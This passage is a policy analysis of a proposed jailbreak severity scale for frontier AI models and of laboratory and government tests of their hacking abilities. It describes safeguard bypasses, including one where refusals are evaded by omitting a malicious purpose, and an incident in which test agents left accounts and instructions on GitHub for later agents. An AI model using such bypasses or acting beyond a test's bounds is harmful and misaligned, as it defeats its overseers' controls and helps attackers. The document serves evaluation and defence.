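The grader cannot lower the level below the calculated one. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but this stops a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing for a lower one. The rule protects less than it seems to, because the company can still favor itself when it scores the axes. The draft is also unclear about whether a grader can raise the level of a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. That matters for the third reason, since two findings that are worthless on their own might be useful together.

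A CJS level can also change while the model stays the same. It rises if a secret technique leaks, because discoverability goes up, and falls if other tools become as capable as the model. Officials who receive a score should therefore ask how old it is.

### Later versions and adoption

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast it responds to new jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

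In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reported that it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. In testimony in June, the Forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). A standard from the Forum could therefore reach OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners. But the November document is a proposal, and there is no public sign that any government has agreed to base decisions on it or on Anthropic's draft.

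### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run code remotely on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, security researchers at Alibaba discovered the flaw on 24 November 2021, when no patch existed.

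In the first of two hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and the example assumes that no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. In the second, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same result. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the rating differs only because other tools have improved.

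The rating depends heavily on the assumption about 2021. Alibaba's researchers had already found the flaw in November, it became public in December, and scanners for it soon followed. A rating made in early December could have been out of date by the end of the month.

A zero today means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have. Log4Shell can still do harm, and attackers were still trying to exploit it in October 2025, almost four years after its discovery.

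As with the catalogued flaws in Amazon's test, a current model may know Log4Shell from its training data, or it may read code well enough to also find new flaws that are just as serious. The score is zero in either case because the scale grades the result, not the model's skill.

### Amazon's June report on the scale

The following application of the scale to Amazon's report is an illustration based on public descriptions, not a rating by Anthropic or the government.

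Suppose first that Anthropic's replication is right and weaker, generally available models can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The capability gain is then zero, so scoring stops and the report is graded CJS-0, even though Amazon's researchers needed only two days and their technique worked on several flaws.

Now suppose that an official doesn't accept the replication. One sensible ground would be reliability, since Anthropic gave no success rates for the weaker models. If Fable 5 got the answer at once and a weaker model needed fifty attempts and an expert to sort them, Fable 5 did give the attacker something extra. The capability gain would be above zero, and the other axes would count:

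- **Breadth** would be above the minimum for finding flaws, because the technique worked on more than one. The exploit code covered only one flaw.
- **Ease of weaponization** would probably be low or middling, since Moussouris described several manual steps between the model's answers and the finished scripts.
- **Discoverability** is hard to score. Amazon kept the technique confidential, which points to zero, but its researchers found it so quickly that other skilled people might have done so too.

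The total would probably be well short of critical, but no longer zero. The whole disagreement about severity therefore depends on the first axis.

The official could also argue from Anthropic's own categories, which count writing exploits as a high-risk use. Amazon's researchers got one piece of exploit code, and by the type of task alone, that looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one. Anthropic can still call it minor because the work was routine and defensive and every model it tested could do it, but this again relies on the comparison with weaker models.

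The scale helps less with the administration's main worry, that a hole in the safeguards might give access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. A technique earns no points for abilities it might unlock but hasn't been shown to unlock. A grader could use their discretion to raise the level, but would have little basis for doing so without a test on harder tasks.

Even so, the scale would have been useful on 12 June, when people disagreed about whether the bypass was serious, because a laboratory could have used it to assess the bypass by comparison.

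### The argument over measuring against existing tools

The argument for measuring against existing tools is that officials have to decide whether restricting a model would reduce the risk. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model stops nobody and burdens its honest users. A scale that ignored the alternatives would rate every model that can read code as dangerous, including those defenders depend on.

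But the baseline for comparison resets with every new model. Suppose five companies release models over six months that can all find a kind of flaw that previously only experts could find. A jailbreak of the first model gets a high score, but a jailbreak of the fifth gets zero because the other four can already find such flaws. Attackers are much better off than six months earlier, yet the latest report shows no cause for concern. If any of the models has published weights, the attackers' gain is permanent.

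The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own organisation, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from an industry-wide approach in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A simple remedy would be to score each jailbreak twice, against the tools available now and against those available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The first score would help officials decide what to do about one model, and the second would show how much the whole field had changed since that date.

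The draft also leaves unclear what counts as an existing tool. It lists scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts with its safeguards working or only after somebody has jailbroken it. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this was very cheap for some of them, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cheaply jailbroken models count as existing tools, the least protected model sets the baseline for everyone, and a company could cite a competitor's poor safeguards as a reason to score its own failure at zero. The better rule is to count what other models do with their safeguards on, and to treat jailbreaks of several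 models as one problem affecting them all.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older scoring system that rates a technique from 0 to 10, based partly on how many models it affects. The CJS scale instead measures breadth by the number of tasks and targets. The number of models matters a great deal to a government, because restricting one developer achieves little if the technique works on every developer's models.

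Small gains can also add up, because an intrusion takes several steps and separate jailbreaks might each save an attacker a little time on a different one. The draft allows for this, since a technique scores higher on breadth if it covers more of the steps, and a grader can raise the level when findings combine. But somebody has to see all the findings to combine them, and a developer mostly sees those about its own models. The Frontier Model Forum is better placed because, according to Meserole, it runs an information-sharing mechanism for the industry. Another gap is that a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners run attacks that experts find easy would score poorly for capability gain, even though the harm to victims doesn't depend on the attackers' skill.

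### Companies that grade themselves

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to frontier models and have helped draft the CJS scale. They benefit if officials see most jailbreaks as minor. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own scoring system for flaws, and would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP is developing a broader rating called AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has a stake in it. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

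The drafters' interest matters most on the capability axis. A developer that wants a low score need only show that some other tool can do the same thing, and it chooses the tools, the number of attempts and what counts as the same. A published scale at least lets an outsider who has the prompts repeat the comparison. Researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme that, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, requires no confidentiality agreement. They can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay them, though, so it relies on people with spare time or another reason to look.

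### Comparison with CVSS

The CJS scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. Vendors, security teams and regulators all use CVSS, so a rating of 9.8 means roughly the same thing to each of them.

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of what else attackers have, so Log4Shell still has the score of 10 it got when it appeared. A CJS level describes an advantage over what attackers already have, and that advantage can disappear. The fixes also differ, because a patch normally closes a software flaw for good on each machine that installs it, whereas the classifier that Anthropic trained against Amazon's technique may miss a reworded version.

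CVSS has often been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. It doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and now uses a method that includes such factors.

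The CJS scale shares part of this weakness. None of its four axes measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic mentions active attacks on power grids or banks when it describes the most severe class. A grader would have to account for active use by raising the level. Resilient Cyber also says the score should reflect where the model is running, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers. The model's location matters greatly to the company, but less to a government worried about attackers who use a model as a tool, because those attackers choose what to connect it to.

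Neither scale records how good the evidence is. A jailbreak that three laboratories have reproduced and one that a single caller has described can both be rated CJS-3. An official who receives only the rating cannot tell which it is, so the report should also state who reproduced the result, on which version of the model and in how many attempts.

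## Controlled tests by laboratories and government institutes

Controlled tests provide some of the detail that a severity rating leaves out. Testers give several models the same tasks, fix the number of attempts and count the successes, so an official can compare a new model with those already on sale. But the tests measure different abilities, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

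### Isolated puzzles

The simplest design is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. A pass means the model has one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does, at a known level of difficulty. The challenge always has a solution, which makes it easier than an attack on a system that may have no usable flaw.

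UK AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels by the expertise they require, from some technical background to ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. This is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this cap limits how long it can work on a problem.

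To compare models with people, UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in expert working time) that the model completes with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend.

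UK AISI couldn't tell by how much, because it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, within a small limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once the testers removed the limit. Researchers call such a test saturated because it shows that a model is at least this good but can't distinguish it from a better one. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem across the industry in July.

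### Exploits for known flaws

Other tests start with a known flaw. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws and awards points for 16 achievements, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. A high score shows that the model can exploit a known flaw, but not that it could have found the flaw itself.

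CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared four models on ExploitBench and a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June.

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
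| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles, but Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits. An official who saw only the puzzle scores would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

An average score can also hide the most important result, which here is whether a model can run its own code on the target. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever doing this. The strongest models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

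### Unknown flaws in real software

The ability to find new flaws is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance what there is to find. In June, the research group Epoch AI found no test of this skill on source code that still left models room to score higher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview reached defenders.

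The rise doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than older models. Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage probably lay in judging how serious flaws were and raising fewer false alarms.

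The same caution applies to developers' own counts. Zhipu reported in August that its next model, GLM-5.3, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This count is hard to interpret without the cost, the number of false alarms and another model's result on the same code. GLM-5.3 also reportedly beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that uses 1,507 old flaws. Epoch AI had suspected two months earlier that CyberGym was essentially saturated, so a narrow lead on it is weak evidence of greater ability.

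In a more demanding test, the security company Irregular gives models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws, and a goal that testers can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws during the tests. One, in the latest release of a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

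A pass on this test is strong evidence because people are using the software at the time of the test. Some challenges, however, are easier than real attacks. GPT-6 Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine only with the browser's sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular's difficulty levels are also only predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (17%) than of the "Easy" ones (14%). Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite".

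### Simulated networks

To take over a company, attackers have to chain many steps. A cyber range tests whether a model can do this on a simulated network, where it starts with a foothold and must find its way to a final target. UK AISI's main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. A model that passes can plan and carry out a long attack without help.

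| Model | Tested in 2026 | Complete solutions in ten attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |

By late July four closed models had solved the range, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview also solved UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three out of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack machinery.

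Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The calculation assumes that attempts don't affect each other. That assumption failed in July during a UK AISI test with open internet access. An agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

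Developers publish range results too. Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios, and several companies report scores on it. In Anthropic's June figures, collected by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its attempts, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the technical document that accompanies the model, described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 27%, and GPT-6 Astra passed Mythos 5 within months, scoring 59%.

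### People with and without the model

A trial with people can measure how much a model helps them, which none of these designs can. Testers randomly assign people to two groups, one with the model and one with ordinary tools, give both the same hacking tasks, and compare how many tasks each group completes and how fast. If the group with the model does clearly better, the model helps people of that skill level. This is close to the capability gain that officials want to know about, since a model might solve a puzzle alone yet add little for an expert who could solve it anyway.

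Trials that measure how much a model helps people take time to organise, and the participants' skills limit what the results show. Officials cannot learn from a trial with students how much a model would help a foreign intelligence service. UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular based their 2026 findings on models working alone. The nearest human comparison is UK AISI's measurement of how long experts take without a model, which does not show how much faster they would be with one.

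### Tests of the safeguards

All the scores so far measure ability. A safeguard test measures how often a model refuses, or how much work it takes to get past the refusals.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways. It first sent 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without mentioning a malicious purpose and counted how many of 300 messages the model completed before it refused. It never refused, so a user could get its help with these exploits by leaving out the malicious purpose.

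The result for its successor, GLM-5.3, was worse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the finding fits what the government institutes saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Prompt tests also understate the problem for any open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

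The public knows of CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic, which didn't say how many attempts, techniques or hours the testing involved. If Anthropic reported the view accurately, testers inside the Commerce Department thought highly of the same safeguards that had worried the department enough to restrict the model. This doesn't contradict Amazon's report, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. A test can show that a particular team failed to bypass the safeguards in the time it had, but not that every other team would fail.

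### What moves a score

**Safeguards.** A model fails any task it refuses, so testers who want to measure ability ask the developer to switch off its classifiers. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their classifiers but left in place the refusals that the developers had trained into the models. The tested models were therefore more capable than the versions customers can buy, and perhaps slightly less capable than what someone who stole the weights could get.

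A model's test results depend partly on how many tokens testers let it use. The Decoder reported in April that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus Research raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A run of that length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a criminal group could easily afford many, and a state could afford thousands. Results also depend on the software that lets the model run commands and keep notes. UK AISI uses a simple version, which it says understates what a model can do.

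Some testers report a model's average success rate per attempt, and others report whether it succeeded at least once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each of its internal cyber ranges and counts one success as a pass. A model that succeeds one time in ten would have an 81% chance of passing. This method suits situations where an attacker can fail without consequence, but on a monitored network, defenders may detect the first failed attempt and block any more.

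Epoch AI attributed much of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Anyone who relied on UK AISI's first report would have underestimated the model that defenders already had.

**Defences.** ExploitBench leaves the target's standard protections on, while ExploitGym, a larger test of the same skill, turns them off. UK AISI's ranges have no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Their designers also built in a route to the target, which a real network may not have.

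### From a range result to a defended organisation

An official who reads that Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts may want to know whether the model could take over a well-run bank.

UK AISI drew the much narrower conclusion that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody had given it access to the network. To judge the risk to the bank, the official would also need evidence that the model could get in, find a route nobody had built for it, and avoid detection long enough to finish. The range tested none of these. UK AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

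Later results fill some of the gaps, including how an attacker first gets in. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits against six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, so even up-to-date browsers were vulnerable. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Stolen passwords could give an attacker the foothold that UK AISI's range assumes.

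The evidence on avoiding detection is more reassuring. In Irregular's separate evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, the success rate on Irregular's narrower exploitation tasks rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

An official can't combine these results to conclude whether a model could rob the bank, because they come from different models under different conditions, and a failure in a test may mean only that the testers stopped too soon. But the narrow conclusion is serious enough to act on, because many small businesses and local public bodies have weakly defended networks. It justifies telling such organisations to install updates and restrict access, as UK AISI did. It gives much less support to the claim that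 the model threatens a country's best-protected systems.

### How CAISI gets access

CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. NIST said the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

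The agreements cover tests both before and after a model's release. Most of the ability scores above depend on developers supplying versions with weakened safeguards, and the classified settings let testers use tasks that the government doesn't want to reveal. After the June order, Anthropic promised to have its technical staff work alongside government testers. That should help the testers find out quickly what a new model can do, but it also involves the company more closely in a test that is supposed to be independent of it.

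Testing an open-weight model requires no agreement with its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without involving the developer. CAISI and UK AISI could run only a selection of their tests on Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public.

These tests are fast enough for some urgent decisions. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, while the company still controlled the weights. If the result had been alarming, governments would have had a few days to ask Moonshot AI to delay publishing them. But the assessment took a week to appear, far longer than the day and a half between Jassy's call and the shutdown of Fable 5. In a case like that, officials need test results from before the release, or a quick comparison with an older model.

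### How long a restriction can keep an ability out of reach

Test scores also help officials estimate how soon attackers could get the same ability from another model. The most important comparison is between closed and open-weight models, because no government can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

Researchers first need a common scale, because models take different tests. CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

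p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. An open model's lag is the time since the best closed models were at its level.

Estimates of that lag in cyber capability are fairly close. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 puzzles, with five attempts at each, and on AISI's cyber ranges. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months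 in general ability since January, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than they are overall.

It is less certain where GLM-5.3 ranks. Fasano and colleagues grouped it with Mythos Preview, which can also build complete exploits on its own, and cited CAISI's finding in September that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a lag of six to seven months would match it with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably. This fits Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though that was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's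 AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

If the lag stays at six to seven months, restricting a model on the day of its release keeps its abilities from most attackers for at most about half a year. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out in June, that period would end around the turn of the year, or sooner if another company sells an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards. Two weeks after the June order, Uren (2026) argued prematurely that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. A month later, Kimi K3 could not complete a single browser exploit of the kind that the best closed models managed about half the time. By October, after the Firefox experiment, Uren's argument was much stronger.

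A half-year lag can still be valuable. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Officials can therefore judge a restriction by whether defenders keep the model and use the time. The June order instead took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the organisations that were using it to find flaws.

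The lag may also change. UK AISI warned that its estimate compares open models with closed ones from before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and does not predict how quickly open models will match that jump. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real lag may be shorter than its estimate. Open models are also cheaper, so an attacker can make up for some of the difference in ability by trying more often. UK AISI estimated that a full run on its range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

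## Classified tests and intelligence warnings

UK AISI's public tests could not show whether Mythos Preview was able to attack well-defended systems. Intelligence agencies can investigate this directly, because they defend such systems at home and break into them abroad. They keep most of their results secret, but in June 2026 a US senator described a secret test of Mythos, and the cyber security agencies of five allied countries issued a joint warning about frontier AI.

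### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who directs the NSA and leads the military's Cyber Command.

Warner was speaking at a public hearing of a different committee. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026) describes a session about the economy, consumer protection and competition with China. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner briefly mentioned Mythos to support his argument for mandatory tests of frontier models before release.

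The remark spread after The Economist quoted it later in June, and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied on X that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats. His guess was sensible, but he did not claim to know how the test had worked.

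Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relates that Joshi later reported a correction from a US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries an Associated Press report in which a US official, who spoke to the agency on 23 June, said that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Both officials were anonymous and may be the same person, so the second account doesn't necessarily confirm the first. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

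The evidence that the NSA tested Mythos is much better than the evidence of what the tests found. Defense One (2026) reported in May, citing several people, that the agency was testing the model. In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Neither report supports the claims of "almost all" or "in hours". Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that officials "across the government" should be looking at these capabilities. He evidently took them seriously, but he spoke weeks before the hearing and described no test result.

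The anonymous official's account is probably closer to the truth. If Rudd said that Mythos had found ways into almost every system it examined, a listener could easily have remembered him saying that it broke into them. But the official had a reason to play the result down, since the NSA helps protect these systems and a successful break-in would embarrass it. Warner also had a motive, because the more dramatic version helped his case for mandatory testing. At most, the public evidence supports the claim that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some very sensitive systems, which is still a serious finding.

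Warner has kept pressing for new rules. By November he was the incoming chairman of the Intelligence Committee and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026). Walsh also reports that Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or foreign actors are behind a rash of network outages.

### What his account leaves out

An official who had only Warner's sentence would need answers to at least five questions before relying on it.

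| Question | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Did the systems' owners authorise the test? | Yes, according to unnamed officials | An authorised test is not a breach |
| What access did Mythos start with? | Nothing | A login or a copy of the source code saves an attacker much of the work |
| How much did people help? | Only Joshi's guess about other tools | Experts may have chosen the targets and rescued failed attempts |
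| Which systems did Warner mean? | No list and no number | An old archive and a weapons network can both be classified |
| What does "broke into" cover? | Perhaps only finding vulnerabilities | It could mean anything from a list of flaws to full control |

The most important detail of the test is what access Mythos started with. The US government keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker first needs an insider or a device that somebody carries across. If the red team started Mythos inside a network, the test showed what an intruder could do after getting in. That would be useful to know, but it would be little evidence of whether a criminal with the same model could reach the network.

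Mythos may not have been connected to the networks. Defense One notes that an agency's "access" to a model can mean several things, from using a service the company controls to running a version inside a government environment. If the NSA used Anthropic's service, testers may have shown Mythos some of the software used on classified systems and asked it to find flaws. The model could then have found vulnerabilities within hours without breaking into anything, which would fit the official's account.

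There is also no comparison with what a human team could have done. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team broke into Pentagon networks using tools that anyone could download. People could therefore already break into sensitive government systems, though Mythos might be faster. To measure how much Mythos adds, the NSA would have to give a human team the same systems, starting access and number of hours.

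Rudd was probably describing Mythos Preview, because Warner spoke only two days after Mythos 5 came out and the NSA had been testing a Mythos model since at least May. The remark is therefore indirect evidence about Mythos 5, which the government restricted the day after Warner spoke, and it is not evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold.

Even on the most alarming reading, the first step after such a test is to repair the systems, and the testers need the model to check the repairs. The official who corrected Joshi said the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos after the June order because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. If the official was right, the order, which was meant to protect national security, interrupted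 the search for flaws in the government's most sensitive networks.

The government has since planned more tests of this kind. In August it told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that it would review new models for several dangers, including the ability to break into classified American systems or the communications networks that control nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Giving each new model the same tasks under the same conditions would let officials compare models, which a single exercise with Mythos did not allow.

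### The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Eleven days after Warner spoke, the heads of their cyber security agencies published a call to action. It has six signatories because both the NSA and CISA signed for the United States.

The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) forecasts that frontier models will "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence. It adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but doesn't specify what will have happened by the end of those months. Near the end, it also uses "months, not years" to describe how quickly assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date. This later claim is easy to accept, because developers release better models every few months. The forecast is bolder because it predicts abilities beyond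 what the industry expects.

Other accounts of the statement differ on what it meant:

- ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary from Australia's signals intelligence agency, applies "months, not years" to risk assumptions.
- New Zealand’s NCSC, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), treats the danger as already present. It refers to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale".
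- CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available within the year.

CyberScoop's version is the easiest to test, but the statement itself names no model and sets no such deadline.

The agencies gave no evidence for the forecast, such as a test or incident, and put no probability on it. They also wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster, but gave no example. CyberScoop noted that the statement does not specifically cite secret or classified sources. The agencies may well have had some, since the NSA had been testing Mythos for weeks, but they may equally have relied on published work such as UK AISI's. In that case, an official who had already read that work would learn nothing new from the statement. The six signatures are not evidence that each agency reached the forecast independently.

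The agencies asked organisations to take five practical steps:

1. Cut unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that don't need them.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, and require strong authentication.
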